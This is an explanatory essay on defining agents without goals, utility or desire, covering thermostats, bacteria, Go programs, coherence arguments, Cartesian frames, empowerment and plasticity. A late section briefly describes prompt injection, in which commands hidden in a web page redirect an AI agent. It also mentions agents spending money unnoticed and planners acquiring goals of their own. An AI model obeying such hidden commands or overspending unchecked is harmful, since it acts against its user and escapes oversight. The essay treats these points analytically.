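# Defining Agents Without Goals, Utility or Desire

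## What is an agent, and what are goals, utility and desire?

An agent is something that acts on its surroundings rather than only being affected by them. Philosophers apply the word to people and animals, economists to buyers and firms, and computer scientists to programs and robots that take in information and respond to it. Most of them add that an agent acts for a purpose, either to get what it wants or to bring about some outcome. Some researchers have tried to define agents without reference to purpose, using the boundary between a system and its environment, control, adaptation or the flow of information instead. They avoid the words goal, utility, desire, purpose and intention. A definition of this kind is called goal-free.

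Whether agents can be defined without goals, utility or desire depends on what exactly the definition leaves out. A thermostat has a set point, an economist's consumer has a utility function and a hungry person has a desire. People ordinarily call each of these a goal, though they are quite different.

### Agents and policies

Even specialists use the word "agent" loosely. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, lists both chemical agents, which cause reactions, and economic agents, which make decisions, and quotes a 1999 AI textbook's statement that the field had no accepted definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which any two things in a causal relationship act on each other, so agents are virtually everywhere. The usual philosophical sense is much narrower and covers only beings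 that can act intentionally.

Computer scientists mostly work somewhere between these two. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from the AI literature. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, and does not mention goals. Five of the other six refer to a goal, a task, an objective or an agenda, but they disagree about whose it is. Franklin and Graesser's agent pursues its own agenda, while Wooldridge's meets its "design objectives", which somebody else chose. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls the second kind an "agent-for", a system that acts for a purpose that matters to someone else, as a letting agent does.

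A policy is the rule that relates a system's outputs to its past inputs and outputs. If h is the history of those inputs and outputs, the policy π gives the next output, π(h), or a probability for each possible output. A simple thermostat's policy is to switch the heater on if the last reading was below 20 °C and off otherwise. This rule describes what the thermostat does without treating warmth as desirable. Any system with inputs and outputs has a policy, so having one is not enough to make a system an agent. The concept is useful because people who disagree about a system's goals can still agree about its policy.

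### Goals and utility functions

A goal is an outcome that someone describes a system as acting to bring about. People disagree about whether the goal is also a fact about the system. An as-if goal is one that an observer ascribes because it helps describe or predict behaviour, without claiming anything about what is inside the system. The best-known version of this is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An inner goal is a state inside the system that represents an outcome and helps cause the behaviour that promotes it.

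The thermostat's set point is a simple candidate for either. The mechanism compares a measurement with this value but does not otherwise rank outcomes. The heater comes on in the same way at 18 °C and at 5 °C, and nothing in the device marks 5 °C as worse.

A utility function ranks outcomes by giving each one a number. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) writes it as U : ran(V) → ℝ, a map from each combination of values that the variables V can take to a real number. If a consumer prefers two apples and one loaf to one apple and two loaves, the first basket gets the higher number. The number records her preference and doesn't measure how much she would enjoy the apples.

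Decision theorists use such numbers to describe choice under uncertainty. Their standard agent, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it, updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule (the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in) and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of o given a, times the utility of o:

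EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that scores routes by time, cost and comfort. Suppose the motorway is clear with probability 0.8, which is worth 10, and jammed with probability 0.2, which is worth 0. The back roads are slow but always worth 7. The motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the taxi takes it. If a traffic report then leads the taxi to believe that the chance of a jam is 0.4, the motorway's expected utility drops to 6 and the taxi takes the back roads, although its utilities haven't changed.

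One can write a goal as a utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome that meets the goal and 0 to every other. Expected utility is then just the probability of success. If the taxi's goal is to arrive by nine, and only a clear motorway makes that possible, it will now take the motorway even after the bad traffic report, because a 0.6 chance of success is better than none. The discomfort of sitting in a jam no longer affects its choice.

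The taxi might compute these sums, or an engineer might have found that its behaviour fits them. The second kind of claim can be very easy to satisfy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* points out that any variable counts as an agent under a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number. That description fits any behaviour, so it makes no informative predictions. The statement that a system maximises utility is informative only if we know which function it maximises and what behaviour would count against the claim.

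### Desire and the belief-desire account

A desire is a mental state that, together with beliefs, moves its holder to act. In a standard example from *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), List desires tea, believes that there is tea in the kitchen, and goes to the kitchen. On the belief-desire account of action, the belief and desire together cause the walk and make sense of it. They must also cause it in the right way. Suppose someone wants to distract a party by dropping a glass, and the thought makes him so nervous that the glass slips. His desire caused the glass to fall, but he did not act. Philosophers have struggled to specify what "the right way" is, and many now hold that an intention is a further kind of state, not a combination of beliefs and desires.

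Philosophers also disagree about how much a desire involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. If Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get herself some, and any pleasure she feels at the thought of it is a side effect. Pettit (1998) makes a similar point in *Desire* about the belief-desire account, which identifies desire by its role alongside belief and not by any particular feeling. Rival theories focus on pleasure or on how rewards shape learning. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes affective desires from goal states, which he thinks many philosophers conflate, and holds that pleasure or displeasure plays a part in nearly all decision making. A machine without feelings could have desires on the first theory, but at most goal states on Carruthers's distinction.

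### Three senses of "functional"

Writers on agency often call a definition "functional". The word has at least three senses, and a reader could take it to mean that the definition does not mention purposes. A thermostat can illustrate all of these senses.

In the first sense, a functional description gives a system's input-output behaviour, which is its policy. For a thermostat, the policy specifies which readings turn the heater on. Two thermostats with the same policy are functionally alike in this sense, even if one contains a bending metal strip and the other a chip.

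In the second sense, a functional description gives the causal role of a part inside the system. Temperature bends the strip, and the bent strip opens the switch. Pettit's remark about desire is functional in this sense because he identifies desire by what it does together with other states. The chip thermostat may have no single part with the strip's role, so two systems can match in the first sense but differ in the second.

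In the third sense, a thing's function is what it is for. The thermostat is for keeping a room at an even temperature, as a heart is for pumping blood. Teleology explains things in this way, by what they are for or what they tend towards. Faulty devices show how this sense differs from the other two. A thermostat wired backwards at the factory heats warm rooms but not cold ones. An engineer could describe its behaviour and parts completely without mentioning that it is broken.

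A definition can be functional in the first two senses and still mention goals. The best-known example comes from *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, courts and states can be agents. Dai (2024) quotes their definition in *Beyond Personhood*. An agent has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment. It also has motivational states, which specify "how it requires things to be in the environment" and so are effectively goals. Finally, it can process the two together, so that it intervenes suitably whenever the environment fails to match its motivational states.

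Their example is a robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright on a table. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) contrasts it with a sunflower that turns to follow the sun. The sunflower also reliably reaches an end, but he thinks it implausible to call it an agent, because the only variation it copes with is the angle of the light. The robot has to handle objects of different shapes, sizes and positions and adjust its movements to suit. A thermostat presumably fails that standard too, although Pettit does not say how much variation is enough. He adds that an agent typically brings about its results because someone designed it to or because selection shaped it to. So he treats the third sense of "functional" as usual in agents, but not as one of the three features.

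Critics find the definition too thin. In *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2016) grants that it captures the mechanical structure of agency but argues that the robot is not an agent in the full sense, because we can attribute beliefs and desires to it only metaphorically. In her view, a full agent also asks whether it has reason to act on a desire. This is a fair requirement for a person or a company, but applying it to every kind of agent would exclude most animals.

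### What makes a concept anthropomorphic

Pauer-Studer's complaint about the robot is one form of a general worry about anthropomorphic concepts, which people formed to describe people and which may carry assumptions that fail elsewhere. The concept of desire carries the assumptions that the holder can feel frustrated, that it can often report what it wants, and that each body has one holder, which lasts from day to day. People readily extend such concepts beyond people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work from 1944 by Heider and Simmel on the tendency to read desires and intentions even into the interactions of animated objects.

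A concept first applied to people can be extended to other things if the inferences it supports for people still hold in the new case. Physicists, for example, still use the word "force" without the suggestion of muscular effort it once carried. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for identifying AI agents, calls agents goal-oriented only in the sense that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It does not claim that they want, fear or enjoy anything. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have taken human intentional action as their model case, and that this makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

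### Five test cases

Trying a definition on particular systems is a good way to find out what it commits its user to. We will use the same five systems throughout.

The first is a rock that happens to block a pipe. It has a large effect on the water, so it acts in the very broad causal sense. But if someone opens a second channel beside it, the rock does nothing in response. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses a similar example, a grain of sand in a current, which moves without organising its movement around any task. A definition that counts the rock as an agent is almost certainly too broad.

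A thermostat responds to change and to the results of its own outputs, since the heater warms the air that the sensor measures. Chai and Railton discuss a similar device, the motion-sensitive light switch, which gives a fixed response to a stimulus, and they credit it with very little agency. They are more willing to apply the word "agent" to a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the dust level.

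Unlike the thermostat, a swimming bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* has no designer. It swims in a straight line for a second or so, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. Its receptors in effect compare the amount of food around it now with the amount a few seconds earlier, and it tumbles less often when the amount is rising. It therefore drifts towards food, with no map and no nervous system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that explanations by desire can sometimes be replaced by equally good explanations by drives, which are more basic mechanisms that need not represent anything. A drive of this kind might explain the bacterium's movement as well as a desire for food would.

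A Go program fits the decision-theoretic picture best. Programs such as AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero look ahead through possible moves and estimate how likely each position is to end in a win, so they compute something close to an expected utility. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton note that it came up with entirely novel moves. However, its programmers chose winning as its objective, and its calculations cover only the board, so it cannot act to protect itself from a power cut.

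The last case is a language model that uses tools over many steps. On its own, the model takes in text and continues it. Engineers surround it with software that runs the commands it writes, feeds the results back as new text and calls the model again. The combined system can work through a long task, such as repairing a program. Dai thinks it reasonable to argue that a capable language model already meets List and Pettit's definition: its weights and activations are the representational states, the user's prompt and the model's fine-tuning supply the motivational states, and generating text is the capacity to act. The argument is weakest on the prompt, because a prompt is an input. It can count as a motivational state only if its effects inside the model keep steering the outputs, and researchers would have to test that by experiment.

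*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent differently, as a combination of goals, persistent memory and a "policy generator" that works out courses of action as the task unfolds. A language model without memory doesn't meet this definition, but a system that keeps context, pursues a user's objectives and adapts to feedback does. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on the frame, which is an observer's choice of where the system ends and which variables count as its inputs, outputs and memory. If the frame includes only the model, the system keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the software passes it back in, but it has a memory if the frame also includes the software and its saved files.

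## Why leave goals out of the definition?

Most definitions of an agent mention a goal or something like one, so a researcher who leaves goals out needs a good reason. Critics of goal-based definitions have offered several. The most technical is that an observer can find a goal in any behaviour, including a rock's.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah explains the problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose we know a system's policy π. We can then write a utility function that rewards the system, after any history h, for doing whatever it does anyway:

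U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

The system's own policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the system maximises U perfectly. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If it twitches once a second, it scores 10 in ten seconds, and it would have scored 9 if it had kept still for one of them. The thermostat that the factory wired backwards also perfectly maximises its own function, and so does the rock in the pipe, if we count staying put as its action.

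Adding up points step by step can reward disobeying the policy if an action ends the run. A robot whose policy is to switch itself off after three seconds stops collecting points when it obeys, so it might score more by disobeying once and carrying on. We can avoid this by instead giving each complete history a score of 1 if every action in it follows the policy, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning face a similar problem. They try to work backwards from a system's behaviour to the reward function that it is optimising. A reward function gives a number to each step, and a policy's value is the expected total, usually with later steps counting for less:

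V(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If every reward is zero, V(π) is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal. A reward of zero is therefore a correct answer whatever behaviour the researchers observe.

Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, as under a constant utility function, so we can't use it to predict behavior. Researchers can exclude the zero reward by requiring the observed policy to score higher than its rivals. Shah's function meets this requirement because it picks out a single policy, but we can write the function down only by copying that policy first.

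One reply is to restrict what a utility function can assign values to. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Shah points out that his construction involves no lotteries and treats entire histories as outcomes, so the axioms rule out almost nothing. They can rule out more if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a particular time.

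Suppose the robot's goal depends only on the position of its arm, and the robot can hold the arm up or down indefinitely. If one position is worth more than the other, the best policy is to keep the arm there. Twitching is optimal only if both positions are worth the same, and then keeping still would be just as good. So no goal about the arm's position explains the twitching, which seems right.

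However, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome. If we count "the arm has just moved" as an outcome, the robot qualifies as a maximiser again. If we exclude everything about the past, we also exclude ordinary goals such as keeping a promise, because whether a person keeps a promise depends on what she said earlier. Other researchers would count only simple utility functions, but they would also have to choose how to measure simplicity.

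Grace (2021) replies to Shah differently, arguing that coherence may allow any behaviour taken alone but does constrain behaviour in combination with the preferences and beliefs inside a system. A shopper who prefers apples to pears and believes that both are free makes a mistake by taking the pear. Coherence can also make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* calls this a "coherence force" and allows that it may often be too weak to matter. The force acts only on things that already have preferences, so we can't use it to identify which things have them.

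The triviality argument is very strong against as-if goals that an observer can choose without restriction, but much weaker against inner goals. A Go program's estimate of its chance of winning is a quantity inside the program, which engineers can locate and alter. Shah himself expects that a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way.

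### Explaining goals by agents

People often explain a goal as what an agent is trying to achieve, and an agent as something that tries to achieve goals. These explanations are circular, so they don't help someone who understands neither word. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* comes close to the same circularity. Its definition of an agent includes goals, which specify "what the agent is trying to achieve", and the paper deliberately leaves open what satisfying a goal requires. This may be reasonable in a working definition, but it won't settle whether a disputed system has a goal.

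In a companion essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah says he wants human well-being to count as a goal, but not "pick actions that start with the letter A". He admits he does not know how to draw that line in theory.

Circular explanations are not always bad. We can't explain what a buyer is without mentioning sellers, yet both concepts are clear. We can also sometimes identify a goal without using the concept of an agent. If we turn a thermostat's dial from 20 °C to 22 °C, the room settles two degrees warmer. We can find the set point, change it and see the effect without deciding whether the thermostat is an agent.

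This reply works by setting a very low bar for what counts as a goal. If a set point is enough, the concept of a goal won't separate people from thermostats. A researcher who wants it to could require that the inner state represent an outcome, but philosophers disagree about representation roughly as much as they do about agency. I think the circularity objection is therefore fair against rich notions of a goal but weak against simple ones.

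Concepts such as control and information also need explaining, so a goal-free definition does not escape the difficulty just by using other words.

### Features that come together in people

Suppose a woman is driving to the airport. Her goal is to catch a plane. She has a car and can drive it, which we can call implementation capacity. She also has situational awareness, because she knows where she is and what the traffic is like. Her planning capacity lets her choose a route that suits her goal and situation.

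People already divide these four features between different systems, though it is natural to expect an agent to have all four because a single person usually does. A driver using a satnav chooses the destination and drives, while the device plans the route. An executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died, so the goal comes from a person who can no longer plan or act. AI developers can divide the features further by writing the goal in a text file, having a language model suggest the next step and using other software to carry it out.

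A planner of this kind takes a situation and a goal as inputs and returns an action. It need not have goals of its own, just as a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to rob the house. But developers who train a very capable general planner might accidentally give it some tendency to pursue goals of its own, which could distort its plans.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division to propose AI systems without goals. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the actions open to a system). Its example of someone without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed and may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Developers could therefore make a system less of an agent by limiting its actions,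 its knowledge or how far ahead it plans.

Bengio and colleagues' main proposal is to keep the intelligence and remove the goal-directedness. A "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. It could, for instance, estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm. They would train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on the real-world effects of its answers. They would also let users ask about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. This is meant to stop it from making its predictions come true by announcing them, as an election forecast might.

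Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn this system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The program itself might not change. Whether there is an agent with a goal would depend on whether we consider the program alone or together with the user and the loop.

The division into features is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent system has goals, but a weaker reason to define agents without them, because each list of features includes goals. Bengio and colleagues define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, and they need goals in that definition to explain what they want to leave out of the machine.

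### Natural kinds and ideal agents

Another argument is about what people expect agents to become. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is rather than what people care about. Gold is a standard example, since all gold has the same atomic number whatever anyone uses it for. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is a plant that a gardener doesn't want.

Treating agents as a natural kind can encourage teleology, which explains how a system develops by the end state it supposedly tends towards. If agents are a natural kind, we might ask what a true agent is like. One answer, from decision theory, is that a true agent maximises expected utility. People act from a mixture of habits, impulses and emotions, so they look like imperfect versions of this ideal. It is then easy to assume that AI systems will get closer to the ideal as they become more capable.

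Critics of this picture treat agency as emerging from simpler activities, such as maintaining a boundary, processing information and modelling oneself. A system could do more of these things without approaching any ideal. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly thought that a person's identity over time consists in other facts, such as continuity of memory and character, and that there is no deeper fact beyond them. On the corresponding view of agency, the word "agent" summarises facts about how a system makes and carries out decisions, a summary that works well for people but may mislead us about machines.

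This argument partly depends on a demanding notion of a natural kind. On a looser view, which philosophers associate with W. V. Quine, a category is a natural kind if it has a useful place in successful science. Agency could then qualify as easily as many concepts in biology. *We are confused about agency*, which mostly argues against the claim in its title, compares agency with life. Living things share principles such as evolution and limits such as those of thermodynamics, but they work by many different mechanisms. The essay argues that expected utility describes ideal agents quite well, but that there will probably never be one clean theory of agents with limited time and computing power. A commenter on the essay disagrees and thinks the flaws in expected utility theory point to a better theory that nobody has found yet.

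I don't think teleology follows from treating agency as a natural kind. Biologists can treat life as a real category without regarding bacteria as failed mammals. Teleology also requires that something push agents towards the ideal, and its defenders usually cite the money pump.

### Preferences with gaps

A money-pump argument is meant to show that some pattern of preferences is irrational. As Johan Gustafsson describes it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a person with the pattern would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she faced. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she starts with A, she will pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She then has A again, but has lost three pennies.

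This is a fairly convincing argument against circular preferences. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or values them equally. Parfit thought that some goods are only roughly comparable. Someone might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and being a good lawyer to being a bad one, but have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer.

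Suppose Sam is a writer who earns £40,000. He would like the job less at £39,000, and he has no preference between being a lawyer and being a writer on either salary, but he does not value the three options equally. If the lawyer's job had the same utility as both writing jobs, the two writing jobs would have the same utility as each other, and Sam would be indifferent to losing £1,000. So no single set of numbers can represent all his preferences.

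Suppose someone offers Sam the lawyer's job. He has no preference against it, so he might accept. The same person then offers him the writing job on £39,000. He has no preference against this either, so he might accept again. He would then have a worse version of the job he started with, even though he could have kept the original.

Sam can avoid this by swapping jobs only when the new one is strictly better than the one he has. He then refuses the lawyer's job and stays a writer on £40,000. But if a writing job on £41,000 were open only to people who had worked as lawyers, this rule would make him miss a job he prefers, because he would refuse to become a lawyer first.

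Under a better rule, Sam may become a lawyer, but he remembers the jobs he has turned down and refuses any job that is worse than one of them. He therefore refuses the writing job on £39,000 and remains a lawyer, which he does not consider worse than where he began. If he knows what offers are coming, he can also choose in advance a plan whose result isn't worse than any other plan's, and stick to it. Neither method requires him to rank writing against law.

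Sam's choice now depends on a job that is no longer available. A critic could object that when he is a lawyer and someone offers him £39,000 to write, the £40,000 he once earned seems irrelevant. But that objection relies on an additional claim about rationality, which Sam can reject. Elliott Thornley makes a more general version of this point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People who cite "coherence theorems" usually mean that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, where some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Thornley says that no theorem establishes this, and that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions.

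A second objection is that Sam's rule is a utility function under another name, since we can always describe him as maximising something. We can, but only in the sense that the twitching robot also maximises something. The money pump argument was supposed to show that Sam must place every job on a single scale to avoid a loss, but he avoids the loss without doing so.

### Goals without utility functions

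Sam has no complete utility function, but he does have goals, such as avoiding a pay cut for the same work. The main weakness of the case from teleology is that utility maximisation is only one account of having a goal. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how people and trained AI systems acquire values, describes an agent as a loose bundle of learned influences, each active only in some situations. Evolution or training could easily produce such an agent, which might never settle into one consistent ranking. We can accept every criticism of the ideal agent and still say that such a system has goals.

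Some AI safety researchers also see little point in removing goals, because their field has been about goal-directed systems from the start. They worry about AI systems with bad goals, want systems that achieve goals for people, and treat stopping the dangerous systems as a goal too.

Critics reply that a worry about certain systems isn't evidence about what most systems will be like. They also question whether an AI system needs a precise goal to be useful and safe, since people often guide institutions with vague mission statements, social norms, and checks and balances. They admit that their lack of a worked-out proposal for AI is a weakness. Their opponents can also point out that companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that pursue profit or complete long tasks, whatever safety researchers choose to study.

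The way people describe AI systems might also affect how the systems behave. A technician who handles enriched uranium might be more careful if she imagines that the metal wants to explode, but imagining this doesn't change the uranium. AI developers, however, train their models on text that people write about AI, and they choose training methods partly based on what they think the models are. Describing AI systems as goal-directed could therefore help make them goal-directed. This is a reason to describe them carefully, but experiments are needed to determine how large the effect is.

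The strongest practical reason to keep goals in the definition comes from engineering. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* contrasts an agent, which pursues a goal, with a process, an operating system's unit for running a program. An operating system can limit a process's memory or stop it without regard to what the program is for. But an agent that rents computers and calls paid services can spend a lot of money before anyone notices, and an engineer needs to know what its work is for to decide whether another hour is worth the cost.

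Goals matter for security too. An AI agent reads web pages and emails with the same machinery it uses to read its user's instructions, so an attacker can redirect it by hiding commands in a page. One question in the paper is which observations should be able to change an agent's goals, and which should change only its beliefs about how to achieve them. A goal-free definition might still identify systems vulnerable to this attack, but an engineer can't explain why obeying the hidden command is a failure without also knowing what the user wanted the system to do.

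## How can an agent be defined without goals?

Researchers who define agents without goals have mostly used one of four other ideas: having inputs and outputs, controlling what happens next, settling into a few outcomes, and adapting when actions start to have different effects. The choice of definition affects which of the rock, the thermostat, the bacterium, the Go program and the language model count as agents.

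### Inputs and outputs

Russell and Norvig define an agent without mentioning goals, as something that perceives and acts. But a reader who doesn't know what an agent is may not know what perceiving and acting are either. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) repeats a complaint that Barandiaran and colleagues made in 2009, that many definitions of agency rely on further terms that nobody has defined.

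Mathematicians can avoid the complaint by treating actions and observations as mere symbols. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, start with a finite set of actions A and a finite set of observations O, each with at least two members. A history is a sequence in which actions and observations alternate. An agent is then any function of this form:

λ : histories ending in an observation → probabilities over A

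An agent is anything with a policy. An environment is a function in the opposite direction, from histories ending in an action to probabilities over observations. If we swap the labels "action" and "observation", every environment becomes an agent and vice versa. For example, a thermostat takes in temperatures and gives out heater settings. The room does the reverse, so it is an agent too.

All five test cases qualify. Even the rock does, because we can list two outputs for it, "stay" and "roll", and write down a policy that always gives "stay". Abel and colleagues use this definition as a starting point because a theorem about every such function will hold for a learning system of any design. They don't use it to separate agents from other things.

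The definition also assumes that someone has already decided where the system ends. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to find the boundary from statistics instead. He works with simple artificial universes in which many variables change step by step under fixed rules. A pattern in such a universe is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To test this, Biehl compares the probability of the whole pattern with the product of the probabilities of its parts:

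log₂ [ P(whole) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …) ]

Biehl scores a pattern by taking the lowest value over all the ways of dividing it into parts. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time. If they are independent, both are on with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the score is log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0 and the lit pair is not an entity. If they always match, both are on with probability 0.5, so the score is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 and the lit pair is an entity. He compares this with living things, since part of an organism appears on its own much more rarely than a whole organism does.

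Biehl's patterns extend through time as well as space, which helps when similar things meet. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule, a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid. If two gliders collide and one comes out, we can't tell which of the two it is, if either, by examining one moment at a time. Biehl thinks Markov blankets, another statistical way of drawing a boundary, also have this problem. But his own measure takes too much computation to calculate exactly for large systems.

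Biehl points out that a soap bubble is also an entity on this measure, so finding entities is only a first step. He then defines action and perception formally. He accepts the common view that an agent must also pursue goals, but he doesn't define goal pursuit. His work gives a way to find candidates for agency, presumably including the rock, without referring to goals.

### Control over outcomes

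An agent can also be defined by what it could bring about, whether or not it would want to. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents this with a matrix. The rows are the agent's options (A), the columns are the possible states of the environment (E), and each cell holds the world that results from that option and that state. Formally, a Cartesian frame is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where · is a function from A × E to the set of possible worlds W.

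In their example, a driver can take a seaside road or a motorway, and the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. They fill the cells with numbers for how much she likes each outcome, but the framework doesn't need them. We can write in the outcomes themselves:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | late, no view | on time, no view | on time, view |
| Motorway | on time, no view | on time, no view | on time, no view |

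*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) defines what an agent in such a frame can do. The agent can ensure a property if some row has it in every column, and prevent a property if some row has it in no column. It controls a property if it can do both. The driver can ensure that she arrives on time by taking the motorway, but she can't prevent it, because even the seaside road gets her there on time unless it rains. She can prevent a view but can't ensure one, so she controls neither the view nor whether she arrives on time.

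Now suppose she discovers a country road that is fast and has a good view in any weather. This adds a third row, with "on time, view" in every column. She can now ensure a view by taking the country road or prevent one by taking the motorway, so she controls whether she gets a view. We have described her new power without mentioning whether she likes views.

The weakness of this approach is that swapping the matrix's rows and columns makes the weather the agent and the driver its environment. In the original frame with two roads, the weather can also ensure that the driver arrives on time, by being sunny, but can't prevent it. It can prevent a view, by raining, but can't ensure one. These are exactly the powers the driver has over the two properties. Garrabrant and colleagues start by assuming free choice between options and don't try to explain it, so we can't use the frame to determine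 which of the two is the agent.

They built the framework for a different purpose, to study how agents combine and divide. A sales department can be a subagent of a company, and a person who has committed herself to one option is a subagent of her earlier, freer self. The framework does at least exclude a rock with only one option. Controlling a property requires one row where it is always present and another where it is always absent, so a rock with a single row controls nothing. But this result depends on the modeller giving the rock one row and the driver two.

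### Empowerment

A Cartesian frame gives yes-or-no answers about control, while empowerment measures it on a scale. Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the influence that an agent has over its environment and can also sense. It uses two concepts from information theory. The entropy H(S) is our uncertainty about a variable S in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between S and A is the amount by which learning A reduces that uncertainty:

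I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

If A is the action and S is what the system senses afterwards, empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(S; A)

In a world without randomness, each action leads to one result, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results that the system can reach and tell apart.

Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. If it moves into a wall, it stays in the same cell. From an open cell it can reach 5 cells in one step, including its own, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, leaving 3 reachable cells and an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In two steps, it can reach 13 cells from an open cell (3.70 bits) but only 6 from the corner (2.58 bits).

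If the robot's sensor can't distinguish two cells, they count as one. If the floor is so slippery that every move ends in a random cell, knowing which move the robot chose doesn't help predict where it will end up, so its empowerment is zero even though it still moves.

Three robots in the same open cell all score 2.32 bits, even if one moves at random, one follows a careful plan to reach a door, and one is programmed to stay still forever. The formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so how a robot actually chooses them doesn't affect the result. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment concerns what the agent may change in the environment but won't necessarily change. It describes the channel from actions to sensors, which depends on the robot's body and position.

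This makes empowerment a poor definition of an agent on its own. It measures what Bengio and colleagues call affordances and leaves out intelligence. A thermostat with two heater settings has at most one bit of empowerment. A Go program choosing its first move on an empty board has about 8.5 bits, because it can choose from 361 points, but a program that plays at random has the same amount. The person with locked-in syndrome in Bengio and colleagues' example would score close to zero.

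An engineer can also build a robot that seeks high empowerment, and this robot would leave the corner for the open floor. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced organisms that behave as if they seek empowerment when they have nothing more specific to do, because keeping options open prepares them well for most needs, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive. They also note that such a robot would be useless for reaching a place with few options, even if its owner wanted it to go there. Seeking high empowerment looks like having a goal, but a system can have high empowerment without seeking it.

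### Plasticity

Empowerment measures how much a system can affect what it will observe. Abel and colleagues add a measure of influence in the other direction, which they call plasticity. It is the amount of information that flows from a system's observations into its actions. If each action comes just before the observation with the same number, we can write it as:

𝔓 = Σᵢ I(O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁)

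The term for step i measures how much the observations so far help us predict the next action, beyond what we could have predicted from earlier actions. The sum over steps is a form of directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990 to study communication with feedback. Abel and colleagues generalise it so that the stretches of observation and action can start and end at different times.

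Plasticity separates the planner from the random walker. Suppose the door north of their cell is open with probability 0.5. The planner goes north if it sees that the door is open and east if it sees that the door is shut. We have one bit of uncertainty about the planner's move until we know whether the door is open, and none afterward, so its plasticity is one bit. The random walker's moves don't depend on the door, so its plasticity is zero. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is also zero for a system that always gives the same output, and for one whose actions depend only on how much time has passed, such as a garden sprinkler on a timer.

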